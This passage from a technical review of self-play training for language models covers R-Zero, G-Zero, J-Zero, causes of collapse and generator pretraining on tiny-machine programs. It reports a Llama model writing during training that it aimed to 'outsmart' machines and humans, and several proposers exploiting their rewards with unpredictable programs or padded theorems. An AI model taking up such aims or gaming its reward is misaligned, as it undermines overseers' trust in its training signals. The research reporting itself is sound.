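| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 |

Larger Qwen models gained more, and most of the gains were in mathematics, although the models trained only on problems about code. The 7B coder model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 6.7 to 20.0, which is only four more problems solved.

The 7B coder model scored 50.4 overall, higher than any comparable model trained on human-written problems. The best of those, ORZ, scored 48.6 after training on 57,000 problems. But ORZ started from the general Qwen2.5-7B model, and Absolute Zero reached 46.8 from the same start, so the 7B coder's lead is partly due to starting from a coding model. On mathematics alone, the best model trained on human-written problems scored 45.8, well above the 7B coder's 39.1.

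Zhao and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed, using the general 7B model. This model scored 39.8 before training and 46.8 after training with the full system. It scored 43.3 when trained only on deduction problems, 43.8 when the proposer saw a fixed prompt instead of its own earlier problems, and 45.4 when the model wrote problems but received no training as a proposer. Training the model to propose problems therefore accounts for only 1.4 of the 7.0 points gained.

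The Llama model sometimes produced worrying reasoning during training. In one example, it wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The researchers cite this as a reason for human oversight but don't establish what caused it.

### R-Zero's gains and its decline

The next table gives R-Zero's averages on seven mathematics benchmarks and three general ones. For comparison, Huang and colleagues also trained solvers on questions from an untrained challenger. The OctoThinker models are versions of Llama with extra training.

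| Model | Mathematics: start | Untrained challenger | R-Zero | General: start | Untrained challenger | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.6 | 45.0 | 49.9 | 26.3 | 28.5 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.6 | 52.1 | 53.7 | 32.0 | 31.3 | 34.5 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.6 | 27.5 | 29.3 | 7.5 | 10.0 | 11.1 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.4 | 37.0 | 38.5 | 11.7 | 21.3 | 23.0 |

Training the challenger mattered more here than training the proposer did in Absolute Zero. The untrained challenger produced only a third of the mathematics gain with Qwen3-4B, but about two thirds with Qwen3-8B. The smaller Qwen model improved more than the larger one.

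In the same comparison, R-Zero beat Absolute Zero on mathematics with all four models, but Absolute Zero scored higher on the general benchmarks with OctoThinker-3B, 16.0 against 11.1. The paper's abstract gives Qwen3-4B a mathematics gain of 6.49 points, but the results in the table give 7.36.

Each round trained the solver for 15 steps. The table follows the mathematics average over four rounds, using the paper's lower figures.

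| Model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

Most of the improvement came in the first round, and every model later lost some of it. None fell below its starting score, so training did not collapse. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) also found that R-Zero levelled off or declined after three rounds, and attributes this to repetitive questions.

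The challenger made the questions harder. The solver from the end of round 1 answered 59 percent of that round's questions correctly, but only 47 percent of those from round 3. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, a 2025 paper on a variant of R-Zero, likewise reports that the solver's accuracy dropped sharply whenever a new set of questions arrived.

Harder questions also made the vote less reliable. Huang and colleagues compared the labels with answers from GPT-4o, which they treated as always right. The share of correct labels fell from 79 percent in round 1 to 69 percent in round 2 and 63 percent in round 3, when more than a third of the solver's training questions had a wrong answer marked as correct. Removing the filter lowered the general average for Qwen3-4B from 31.2 to 26.7, close to its score before training.

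### Bringing in outside text

One response is to give the proposer material the model didn't write. SPICE, which Bo Liu, Chuanyang Jin and colleagues introduced in 2025, runs self-play on a large corpus of documents. A document can contain facts the model never learned and supply an answer that doesn't depend on a vote.

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) write in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that systems with an outside source usually put its content into the prompts the model uses to write and evaluate problems. They note that this can add information missing from the model's original training, which most self-play systems can't do.

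Search engines can serve the same purpose. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), a proposer writes questions with checkable answers for a solver that learns to search for information. The paper reports that the resulting agents match or outperform strong agents trained on human-written questions. *LongZero* (2026) trains a model without human data to reason over long texts.

Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) argue in *J-Zero* that a system that draws on a fixed collection of outside text can learn only what the collection offers, and may reinforce the model's existing biases.

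### G-Zero: rewarding a useful hint

For requests such as advice or a short story, there is no program to run, and ten good answers may all be different. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, which appeared in May 2026, therefore have the proposer write a request $q$ together with a hint $h$. The solver, which the paper confusingly calls the Generator, first answers without the hint. The program then measures how much less likely that answer becomes once the solver sees the hint. For an answer of $T$ tokens $a_1,\dots,a_T$, the proposer's main reward is

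$$\delta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\log \pi(a_t\mid q,a_{<t}) - \log \pi(a_t\mid q,h,a_{<t})\Big].$$

If every token has a probability of 0.5 without the hint and 0.4 with it, $\delta$ is about 0.22. If the hint contains nothing new to the solver, the probabilities hardly change and $\delta$ is close to zero. Averaging over tokens keeps the proposer from raising its reward just by writing requests that call for long answers. Further penalties discourage repetitive requests and hints longer than 200 characters.

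The solver then answers each request with and without the hint. Direct preference optimization trains it to prefer the hinted answer without seeing the hint, so it should learn to give the better answer unaided. As with a progress reward, the proposer benefits from finding something the solver can still learn.

However, $\delta$ measures only how much the hint changes the answer. A hint to answer in rhyme could change it greatly without improving it. Schmidhuber's 1995 reward based on KL divergence had the same weakness. The convergence theorem in *G-Zero* assumes that the hinted answer is nearly always better, and it applies to an idealised version of the method.

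The program also discards the half of the pairs with the highest $\delta$, because their hints are more likely to give away the answer or push the solver too far from its usual behaviour. The solver therefore trains only on the smaller shifts, even though the proposer is trained to produce large ones.

Two rounds of G-Zero raised the average over seven measures of chat, instruction-following and mathematics from 34.0 to 35.4 for Qwen3-8B and from 42.8 to 43.9 for Llama-3.1-8B. R-Zero lowered both averages, to 32.6 and 40.9, although it raised Qwen's mathematics scores more than G-Zero did. G-Zero's gains are small, and two rounds are too few to show whether they last. After one round, training on all the pairs gave an average of 34.7, close to the 35.0 from training on only the lower half.

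### J-Zero: a judge that also learns

J-Zero, from August 2026, uses a third model as a judge to score the solver's open-ended answers from 0 to 1. That score is the solver's reward. The challenger's reward is 1 minus the solver's average score, less a penalty for repetition. Chu and colleagues call the game adversarial but not strictly zero-sum, because the challenger also has to keep its tasks varied and well formed.

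Unlike the other proposers, this challenger earns the most when the solver always does badly, so a separate filter has to remove hopeless tasks. The filter keeps the tasks on which the solver's scores vary most, and the solver trains only on those.

A fixed judge would limit the solver, which can't learn distinctions that the judge doesn't make. But a judge trained on its own scores could reinforce its mistakes. Chu and colleagues instead train it on pairs of answers whose order they infer from how the models produced them. One kind of pair ranks the solver's answer above the challenger's, because only the solver has practised answering. For the other kind, the challenger splits a task into parts, the solver answers them, and the challenger combines the results. The judge learns to rank this answer above one that the solver wrote in a single attempt. For a better answer $y^+$ and a worse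 one $y^-$ to task $x$, the judge's loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(J(x,y^+)-J(x,y^-)\big),$$

where $J$ is the judge's raw score and $\sigma$ converts the difference into a probability.

These rankings are assumptions about averages. In the first round, the challenger and solver have barely diverged, so the challenger's answer may often be just as good. Splitting a task can also make the result worse, for instance by breaking up a story.

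Chu and colleagues report that J-Zero beat rival methods by an average of 4.2 points on tasks with checkable answers and 8.0 points on open-ended ones. They also report that it kept improving for at least ten rounds, while R-Zero and G-Zero declined after two. J-Zero uses no outside tasks, but its judge starts as Skywork-Reward-V2, a model already trained to score answers, which gives it outside help that R-Zero lacks.

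### Do these loops add ability?

A common objection is that such training only draws out what the model already learned from human text in pretraining. In R-Zero, the questions, answers and labels all come from copies of one model. If that model answers a question correctly 6 times out of 10, training on its most common answer might raise that to 10 out of 10. Its benchmark score would improve, but a vote among ten answers from the original model would already have given the right result.

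Several results fit this account. Most of R-Zero's gain came within 15 training steps, which is more typical of a model becoming more consistent than of one learning new mathematics. Absolute Zero improved mathematics scores without training on any mathematics problems, so it probably strengthened general habits such as working step by step. It also helped Llama much less than the Qwen models, perhaps because Llama had less ability to draw out, though a weaker model might also just learn more slowly. The good results with untrained proposers show that practice matters more than the competition between proposer and solver, but they don't show whether practice teaches the model anything new.

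The objection is weaker in principle. Liu and colleagues accept that the proposer and solver draw on the same pretrained weights, but reply that a learner with limited computing power can still gain from reworking information it already has. The rules of Go are enough to determine the best move, yet AlphaGo Zero had to play millions of games to become good at finding it. Absolute Zero also gets information from outside the model, because running code in Python produces outputs that the model may have been unable to predict.

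Some experimental evidence supports this side too. Huang and colleagues gave R-Zero's solvers further training on human-labelled problems. The best scores were higher than with the labelled problems alone, by 2.35 points for Qwen3-4B and 3.69 points for Qwen3-8B. R-Zero had therefore contributed something that this human data didn't, though it may have done so by drawing out a different part of what the models already knew.

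The benchmark scores can't show whether training lets the model solve problems it couldn't solve before, because they measure how often a single answer is right. A better test would give the original model hundreds of attempts at each problem and check whether the trained model solves any that the original never does. The test would need to ask for proofs or programs, because short answers can be guessed. AIME answers, for example, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right one about 63 percent of the time.

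The objection probably explains most of R-Zero's gain, because the gain came early and the labels became unreliable. There is a stronger case that Absolute Zero teaches the model something new, since its answers come from outside the model, but its published scores don't show how much of the improvement is new ability.

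## Why problem-writing language models stall or collapse

Language models that write their own problems often improve for a few rounds and then stop, and some end up far worse than they started. In 2026, several groups looked for the cause and variously blamed problems without a valid answer, repetitive problems, proposers that exploit their reward, and data with nothing left for the model to learn.

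### Training with and without a gate

Pu and colleagues ran the most tightly controlled experiment. As in Absolute Zero, one model is both proposer and solver. Qwen3-4B-Base writes a Python function with an input, then predicts what the function will print. The researchers varied the proposer's reward, the solver's reward and the data gate, a filter that decides which problems the solver trains on.

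With the gate on, Python runs each program twice, and the problem enters the training pool only if both runs succeed and give the same output. With the gate off, every response in a readable format enters the pool.

The solver answers each problem 16 times. A grounded reward gives an answer 1 if it matches Python's output, while a self-consistency reward gives it the fraction of the 16 answers, including itself, that agree with it. The proposer's reward is always 1 minus the solver's success rate. For a grounded proposer, success means matching Python's output, and for an ungrounded one, it means matching the output the proposer claimed when it wrote the problem.

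Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a small language they designed themselves, which the model can't have learned in pretraining. It has 15 operators, such as addition, maximum and if-then-else, and every valid expression evaluates to a single whole number. The table gives test accuracy in both languages.

| Proposer | Solver | Gate | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 14% | 53% |
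| grounded | grounded | on | 71% | 61% |
| grounded | self-consistency | on | 67% | 63% |
| ungrounded | self-consistency | on | 67% | 60% |
| grounded | grounded | off | 0.2% | 50% |
| ungrounded | grounded | off | 0.6% | 58% |
| grounded | self-consistency | off | 0.2% | 38% |
| ungrounded | self-consistency | off | 0.7% | 18% |

In Python, the gate determined whether training succeeded, whatever the rewards were. With the gate in place, a solver whose reward never used the correct answers came within 4 points of the fully grounded system. The results were similar on two other tests, predicting a function's input and writing code.

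The results on the small language are weaker evidence that training helps. The gated runs gained 7 to 10 points, but the test had only 150 problems, so each score has a standard error of about 4 points. Pu and colleagues report a single result for each combination, and they didn't try an ungrounded proposer with a grounded solver behind the gate.

### Two routes to collapse

A self-consistency reward scores each answer by the fraction of the solver's answers that match it, so the solver can learn to agree with itself without being right. A solver that answered 0 to every problem would get the full reward. Suppose the solver answers one problem 16 times, giving the answer 5 ten times and six different answers the other times. Each 5 earns about 0.63 and each of the others earns about 0.06. The average is 0.41, so training makes 5 more likely, even if it is wrong. Once all 16 answers agree,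 they all earn 1, none is better than average, and the solver learns nothing more from that problem.

Pu and colleagues call this state a self-consistent attractor. To detect it, they measured the gap between the solver's self-consistency reward and its actual accuracy. Without the gate, the gap rose to about 1, its maximum, within roughly 200 training steps, which means the solver almost always agreed with itself and was almost always wrong. With the gate on, the gap stayed small, probably because correct reasoning about a program with a definite output leads to the same answer every time, so agreement and correctness mostly coincide.

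A grounded solver collapses differently when there is no gate. The proposer can then write programs whose output depends on random internal settings, how Python displays decimals, or side effects. The solver can't predict these outputs, so the proposer earns close to the full reward, as a curious agent does with the coin. These programs fill the pool, and Python's output no longer gives the solver a useful reward.

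This explains why the solver stops learning, but not why its accuracy falls from 14 percent to below 1 percent. Training the model to write these programs may also damage it as a solver, because both roles use the same parameters.

In the small language, where expressions can't have ambiguous values, grounded solvers stayed near their starting accuracy even without a gate, but self-consistency solvers fell well below theirs. Ambiguous outputs therefore seem necessary for a grounded solver to collapse, but not for a self-consistency solver.

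In Python without the gate, a self-consistency solver reached the attractor in fewer steps with a grounded proposer than with an ungrounded one, although one would expect grounding to slow the collapse. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They suggest that a grounded proposer writes cleaner programs, on which the solver can more quickly learn to agree with itself.

That explanation is hard to reconcile with the same paper's claim that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous problems. In the small language, the solver's final score was higher with the grounded proposer (38 percent) than with the ungrounded one (18 percent), so the paradox may be specific to the Python runs.

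### How much bad data the loop can tolerate

The researchers then let the gate admit a random share of the programs it would normally reject. They tested seven leak rates from 0 to 100 percent, using an ungrounded proposer and a self-consistency solver.

The first threshold was at a leak rate of about 5 percent, where the gap between the solver's reward and its accuracy on the training problems jumped from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy hardly changed, from 67.4 to 66.8 percent. The second was between 20 and 40 percent, where test accuracy dropped from 65.1 to 0.4 percent. But the average over a broader mix of tests was still slightly above its starting level at a leak rate of 40 percent, and fell below it only at 70 percent.

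Collapse came earlier than theory for a fixed set of problems would suggest. Ali Rad and colleagues had proved that training with an unreliable checker becomes harmful when Youden's index falls below zero. For the gate, this index is the share of valid programs it admits minus the share of invalid ones:

$$J = 1-\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the leak rate. At a leak rate of 40 percent, $J$ is still 0.6. Pu and colleagues explain the difference by feedback, because the bad problems in the pool also influence what the proposer writes next. The leak rate is also not the share of bad problems in the pool. If half of all proposals were invalid, a 40 percent leak would make 29 percent of the admitted problems bad, and that share would grow if the proposer wrote more invalid programs.

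### Running out of problems behind a strict gate

The gate prevented collapse, but the proposer still ran out of new problems. In the fully grounded run, the solver learned quickly for about 160 steps, while the proposer was still contributing new problems. It then learned more slowly from problems stored in the pool and stopped improving after about 440 steps. Late in the strict-gate run of the leak experiment, only 0.7 percent of proposals entered the pool.

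With a less strict gate, the share of proposals that qualified stayed flat at leak rates up to 20 percent and rose only where training had already collapsed. Pu and colleagues conclude that the difficulty requirement causes the shortage, because the proposer can no longer find enough problems at the right level for the solver.

They also tried a strict gate for 150 steps, followed by a 5 percent leak. This run kept up with the strict one until step 400, but at step 500 it scored 48.1 percent, compared with 68.6 percent for the strict run. The model trained with a 5 percent leak from the start scored 66.8 percent, so some of the drop may be chance variation between runs. The researchers recommend keeping the gate strict and adding outside problems from time to time.

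### The same skills in new words

Li and colleagues attribute R-Zero's decline to repetition. R-Zero penalizes similar wording within a batch, but the challenger can still repeat questions from earlier rounds, or change a puzzle about chickens and rabbits into one about cars and wheels that needs the same reasoning.

Their system, R-Diverse, keeps a memory of past questions and compares them by the skills they require. A separate coding model turns each question into a short Python solution with generic variable names, and another model converts the solution into a list of numbers. The similarity of two questions is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. The challenger then pays a penalty for resembling the stored questions:

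$$\tfrac12\big[s_{\max}-0.5\big]_+ + \tfrac12\big[s_{\text{mean}}-0.25\big]_+.$$

Here $s_{\max}$ is the similarity to the closest stored question, $s_{\text{mean}}$ is the average similarity to all stored questions, and $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. A question with $s_{\max} = 0.9$ and $s_{\text{mean}} = 0.35$ has a penalty of 0.25. Since the reward for difficulty is at most 0.5, the penalty takes away at least half of that reward. The solver also trains on some stored questions so that it doesn't forget older skills.

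With Qwen3-4B, R-Zero's mathematics average had fallen to 42.9 by the fifth round, almost back to its starting level. R-Diverse kept improving and reached 52.6. It reached 49.6 without the memory penalty and 50.5 without the comparison by skill, so both parts helped.

GPT-4o also judged whether each new question was equivalent to one of its three closest predecessors. By the fifth round, the share of repeats had risen from 71 to 84 percent in R-Zero and fallen from 59 to 53 percent in R-Diverse. Since more than half of R-Diverse's questions were still repeats, a loop can apparently tolerate a lot of repetition as long as it also gets enough new material.

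### Blocking words at random

*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2026) reports that R-Zero's proposer narrows even sooner, with most of the change between the first and second of five rounds. Standard measures of repeated wording stayed flat throughout, so they did not show the narrowing.

To fix this, they block a random 15 or 25 percent of the proposer's vocabulary in each batch, except for the tokens needed for formatting. The blocked tokens change every time, so the proposer can't rely on one fixed template. They also train the solver to match the proposer's stated answer, whereas R-Zero uses the majority vote.

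| Vocabulary blocked | 4B solver | 8B solver |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.1 | 38.9 |
| None | 38.3 | 39.4 |
| 15% | 39.3 | 41.1 |
| 25% | 36.5 | 43.8 |

The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks. The larger model benefited from stronger blocking, but the smaller one did worse with it than with no blocking. Blocking also lowered the average from 38.8 to 37.4 when an 8B proposer wrote problems for a 4B solver.

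Although 25 percent blocking made the problems more varied, by the fifth round GPT-4.1-mini agreed with only 32 percent of the 8B proposer's stated answers, compared with 38 percent without blocking. In one problem from these experiments, John buys four fish and returns half, which leaves two, but the proposer's answer is four.

Dineen and colleagues tested whether variety helps apart from correctness. They took the final problems from the 8B runs, kept only those whose answers GPT-5-mini confirmed, and trained a fresh 4B model on each set. Across seven benchmarks, the model trained on the varied problems averaged 41.3 and the one trained on the ordinary problems averaged 38.2. This is good evidence that variety matters even when the answers are right, although two of the benchmarks had only 30 problems each.

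### A proposer that exploits its reward

Wrong answers aren't an issue in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, because its problems are theorems in Lean 4, a language in which a compiler checks every proof. Even so, the proposer can earn rewards for problems of the right difficulty that don't help the solver with anything else.

The method, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), starts with 3,323 human-derived problems, called targets. For each unsolved target $x$, the proposer writes a simpler related problem $\tilde x$, and the solver attempts it 8 times. A third copy of the model, the guide, scores how relevant and how clearly stated the new problem is. The proposer's reward is the product

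$$R = R_{\text{solve}}(\tilde x)\cdot R_{\text{guide}}(x,\tilde x).$$

$R_{\text{solve}}$ is $1-s$, where $s$ is the solver's success rate, but it is zero if every attempt fails or the problem is among the easiest 30 percent in the batch. This score is multiplied by the guide's score, so the reward is zero whenever the guide's score is zero, even for a problem of ideal difficulty.

Without the guide, over 80 percent of the proposer's new problems eventually had conclusions of the form "A or B or C", compared with less than 10 percent of the targets. The conclusions also became nearly ten times as long. A long statement like this can be hard to work through, but the solver needs to prove only one part, so it may learn little about the target. The unguided proposer wrote more usable training problems than the guided one, but its solver solved fewer targets.

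The researchers fitted curves to estimate what percentage of targets each method would eventually solve, and got 67.1 percent with the guide and 65.5 percent without it. This 1.6-point difference is small given that the estimates varied by about 1.1 points when the researchers dropped some of the data.

Showing the proposer an unsolved target seems to matter more. With neither a target nor a guide, SGS did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets alone. A proposer that was given the targets but received no training did better, but the solver soon had nothing more to learn from its problems.

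The solver can also cause the stall. When the researchers trained it with CISPO, another common algorithm, its answers became almost identical from one attempt to the next. It then solved most problems either every time or never, which gave the proposer hardly any reward to learn from. A better proposer reward wouldn't have been enough, because the problem was in the solver.

### Measuring what is left to learn

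Liu and colleagues look for a more general explanation. In their view, self-play stalls when its data no longer contain more learnable information from one round to the next. To define this, they imagine an observer, a model with limits on its size and computing time. Among all the observers within those limits, let $P^*$ be the one that minimizes

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\Big[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\Big],$$

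where $|P|$ is the number of bits needed to describe the observer and the second term is its expected prediction loss on the data $X$. The length $|P^*|$ is the epiplexity of the data, the structure that the observer can learn. The loss that remains under $P^*$ is the bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to it.

A constant and a series of coin tosses both have low epiplexity, but bounded entropy is low for the constant and high for the coin tosses. The sum of the two quantities resembles the one in Schmidhuber's compression progress, but it depends explicitly on the observer's limits, so the digits of π can look random to one observer and regular to another.

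Nobody can search through all possible observers, so Liu and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training a model on the data. They add up its loss on each token $Z_i$ at first sight and subtract the loss of the fully trained model on the same tokens:

$$\sum_i\Big(\log_2\frac{1}{P_i(Z_i)}-\log_2\frac{1}{P_M(Z_i)}\Big).$$

$P_i$ is the model just before it trains on token $i$, and $P_M$ is the final model. In the earlier toy example, the pattern's losses of 1.0, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0 bits add up to 2.0, and the final loss is zero, so the estimate is 2.0 bits. The estimate is zero for both the coin and the constant.

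Liu and colleagues first measured the epiplexity of code problems of the kind Absolute Zero uses. Stronger proposers wrote problems with higher epiplexity. Problems that asked for a whole program had higher epiplexity than those that asked for an input or an output. Epiplexity rose with the size of the observing model up to a point and then fell, perhaps because the largest models memorized the data.

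They then trained Qwen2.5-3B with Absolute Zero's method for nine rounds. The table shows the solver's reward and the epiplexity of the problems, in thousands of bits, for some of these rounds.

| Round | Find the input: reward | Epiplexity | Write the program: reward | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 49 | −0.30 | 76 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 49 | −0.27 | 459 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 50 | −0.16 | 77 |
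| 7 | 0.88 | 181 | −0.19 | 462 |
| 8 | 0.91 | 183 | −0.19 | 77 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 49 | −0.15 | 474 |

The solver's reward mostly rose, while epiplexity jumped around without a trend. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that rewards can rise even when the data is unstable or degenerate. But for each kind of problem, the epiplexity values cluster around two levels with little in between. The estimate depends on which pass through the data gives the smallest total, so some of these jumps may come from the method switching between passes.

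Liu and colleagues recommend making models larger over time, actively searching for outside information, and using proposers and checkers that improve along with the solver, but they didn't train a system with these changes. They also point out that epiplexity is new, has had little validation, and may count structure that doesn't help with the task.

### Where the diagnoses conflict

Some of the disagreement disappears if collapse and stalling have different causes. Bad data can explain why a model falls below its starting point, as it did in Python without a gate. Repetition and reward exploitation better explain why the solver stopped learning with the gate in place and why the proposer in Lean began to write useless theorems, since bad data can't account for either.

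Results differ on how much bad data a solver can train on before it collapses. Pu's solver collapsed when the gate let through 40 percent of invalid programs. But the solver that improved the most was in the 8B run with 25 percent of the vocabulary blocked, where GPT-4.1-mini confirmed only 325 of the 1,408 answers (23 percent) to problems in the solver's difficulty range.

R-Zero and its variants may avoid collapse because they stop training too early to reach it. Pu's self-consistency solvers took about 200 steps to reach the attractor, while Li and colleagues trained theirs for 15 steps a round, or 75 in all. This comparison is rough because the batch sizes differ. Problems with wrong answers can also still be well formed and give the solver useful practice, unlike programs that don't run.

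The evidence on variety conflicts too. Dineen and colleagues found that blocking words gave the 8B model more usable problems and a better solver. In Lean, the proposer without a guide also produced more usable problems, but its solver did worse. Epiplexity doesn't resolve this conflict. Blocking 25 percent of the vocabulary raised it by about 35 percent, but the 4B solver trained on those problems did worse than the one trained without blocking.

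None of these studies compares the diagnoses on the same stalled model. A direct test would be to save a model when it stops improving, then train several copies of it, each on a different set of new problems. The sets would be equal in size and difficulty, and all but one would have verified answers.

| New problems | If learning restarts only with these problems, the cause was probably |
|---|---|
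| The proposer's usual problems, with the answers verified | wrong answers |
| Problems that need skills missing from the pool | repetition |
| Problems that a guide rates as relevant to unsolved targets | reward exploitation |
| Problems with high epiplexity | too little learnable information |

A copy that continued with the proposer's usual unverified problems would serve as the control. Another copy would train on human-written problems. If only that copy improved, the proposer would be the limit, but for a reason outside these diagnoses. If even the human-written problems didn't help, the solver would be the limit. It might have lost its variety, as with CISPO, or be too small to learn more.

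## Pretraining on programs written by a generator

Language models that write their own problems have already learned from human text, so it is hard to tell what self-play adds. In September 2026, Cowsik and colleagues avoided this by training both the generator, which writes programs, and the learner, which predicts their output, from random parameters. They then tested the learner on text, pictures, sound and other data it had never trained on.

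### Programs for a very small machine

The programs run on a simulated machine with a row of memory cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255. They are written in a variant of Brainfuck with eight basic instructions, which move one cell left or right, add or subtract 1, read a byte, output a byte, and open or close a loop that repeats until the current cell is 0. For example, `+[.++]` sets the first cell to 1, then repeatedly outputs it and adds 2, so the output is 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 255, then wraps round to 1.

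With enough time and memory, such a machine can run any computation, so in principle the generator can produce any pattern that a computer can. The read instruction returns random bytes, so one program can produce many different outputs. Every string of instructions runs, because the machine ignores unmatched brackets and stops at a time limit. The researchers also added ten shortcuts for common combinations of instructions, such as those that clear a cell.

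In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025), Peter Bloem explains with an analogy why even random programs make better training material than random bytes. A monkey at a typewriter must type every character of a text correctly, while a monkey at a computer only has to type a program that outputs the text. With 18 instructions and an end marker to choose from, the chance of randomly typing `+[.++]` and then stopping is 1 in $19^7$, or about 1 in 900 million. The chance of randomly typing just the first four bytes of the program's output is 1 in 4.3 billion.

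### One round of training

Each round has four steps:

1. The training code assembles a pool of fresh programs from the generator, mutated copies of earlier successes, and programs replayed from earlier rounds.
2. The machine runs them all. Replayed programs get new random input.
3. The learner takes one gradient step to predict each output byte from the bytes before it.
4. Each program gets a reward, and the generator takes a reinforcement-learning step.

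A mutation adds, removes or replaces one instruction. To keep the mutated programs varied, the training code sorts successful programs into 36 groups by length and by how deeply their loops are nested. It keeps up to eight programs in each group and chooses among the groups with equal probability, so it mutates rare kinds of programs as often as common ones. Stored rewards shrink by 3 percent a round, because a program that was useful earlier may no longer be.

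The generator also trains to imitate the programs in the pool, in proportion to their rewards. A penalty keeps it close to a monkey's random typing:

$$J = \mathbb{E}[r(x)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,g_0), \qquad g_0(x) = 19^{-\ell(x)}.$$

Here $r(x)$ is the reward for program $x$, $g$ is the generator's distribution over programs, $\ell(x)$ is the program's length including the end marker, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A generator that always wrote `+[.++]` would incur a penalty of $7\beta\ln 19$, or about $20.6\beta$, and one that always wrote the same 50-token program would incur about $147\beta$. The penalty therefore discourages both generator collapse and needlessly long programs.

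### The gradient-alignment reward

A reward for difficulty would fail quickly on this machine. The program `+[>,.<]` reads random bytes and outputs them until it reaches a limit, and no learner can predict them at an average cost below 8 bits per byte. Cowsik and colleagues therefore wanted a reward for material that extends what the learner has recently been learning, an idea close to Schmidhuber's improvement reward of 1991. For a program with output $y$ in round $e$, they chose

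$$r = \Big|\big\langle \nabla L(y;\theta_e),\; P_e \odot (\theta_{\lfloor e/2\rfloor}-\theta_e)\big\rangle\Big|.$$

The learner's current parameters are $\theta_e$, and $\theta_{\lfloor e/2\rfloor}$ are its parameters from halfway through training so far, so round 1,000 is compared with round 500. The gradient $\nabla L$ gives the direction of parameter change that would raise the loss on $y$ fastest. $P_e$ comes from the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, and gives less weight to parameters whose gradients have been large. The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results.

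Without $P_e$ and the absolute value, this would be a straight-line estimate of how much the loss on $y$ has fallen since the halfway round:

$$L(y;\theta_{\lfloor e/2\rfloor}) - L(y;\theta_e) \approx \big\langle \nabla L(y;\theta_e),\; \theta_{\lfloor e/2\rfloor}-\theta_e\big\rangle.$$

But the estimate uses the slope at the current parameters, which is almost flat for a sequence that the learner has mastered, so the reward for that sequence is close to zero however much its loss has fallen.

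Suppose the learner has two parameters, which have moved from (0, 0) to (4, 1) since the halfway round, and $P_e$ is (1, 2). The rescaled difference is then (−4, −2). The table gives made-up gradients for four outputs.

| Output | Loss in bits per byte | Gradient | Inner product | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 0.01 | (−0.01, 0) | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Random | 8 | (1, −1.8) | −0.4 | 0.4 |
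| Useful | 3 | (−1, −0.5) | 5 | 5 |
| Partly forgotten | 3 | (1, 0.5) | −5 | 5 |

The random output has the highest loss and the largest gradient, but that gradient is almost perpendicular to the rescaled difference. With a million parameters, two unrelated directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, which happens much less often in two dimensions.

In the last row, the learner has been moving in a direction that makes the output harder to predict, but the generator still gets the full reward because of the absolute value. This may help by bringing back material that the learner is forgetting. The game isn't zero-sum, because the generator gets the most reward from programs that the learner can still learn from.

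### What happened when the reward changed

The researchers tested variants of the reward on a learner with a million parameters and averaged the predictions of several runs, usually four. The table gives the loss in bits per byte on data the learner never trained on. Assigning the same probability to all 256 byte values gives a loss of 8 bits per byte.

| Generator's reward | Web text | C code | Melodies | Pictures | 8-bit audio |
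|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen reward | 5.34 | 4.16 | 2.20 | 5.96 | 2.27 |
| No absolute value | 5.06 | 4.10 | 2.21 | 6.14 | 2.45 |
| Rewards shuffled among programs | 5.96 | 4.79 | 3.26 | 7.14 | 2.91 |
| Parameter change over one round only | 6.39 | 4.95 | 3.35 | 7.22 | 3.39 |
| Measured fall in loss | 7.40 | 6.37 | 4.14 | 7.59 | 3.67 |
| No generator, random programs | 7.75 | 7.92 | 7.09 | 7.83 | 3.93 |
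| Negated reward | 10.62 | 10.60 | 11.00 | 10.59 | 7.67 |

The learner did worse than blind guessing on nearly everything when the reward was negated, so the reward distinguishes better programs from worse ones. The absolute value matters less. Cowsik and colleagues say it helps, but the version without it did slightly better on text and C code.

The result with shuffled rewards is harder to explain. Shuffling removes the link between a program and its reward, yet the learner still got between 37 and 83 percent of the improvement over random programs, depending on the dataset. Much of the gain therefore doesn't depend on rewarding the right programs. Mutation and replay may account for some of it, but the experiment doesn't isolate their effects.

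Measured progress, the variant closest to the 1991 reward, did little better than random programs on text and pictures. Some of its runs failed badly and pulled down the average, but even a good one scored only about 7.0 on text. One likely reason is that each step trains the learner on the whole pool at once, so the change in loss on one program's output also depends on all the others. The comparison also favored the chosen reward, which the researchers had picked after trying several at small scale.

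### Loss on data the learner never saw

For the main experiments, the researchers trained models of various sizes, all below 25 million parameters, on up to 34 billion bytes of program output. For each dataset, they found the lowest loss reached with each amount of computing $C$ and fitted the curve

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-b}.$$

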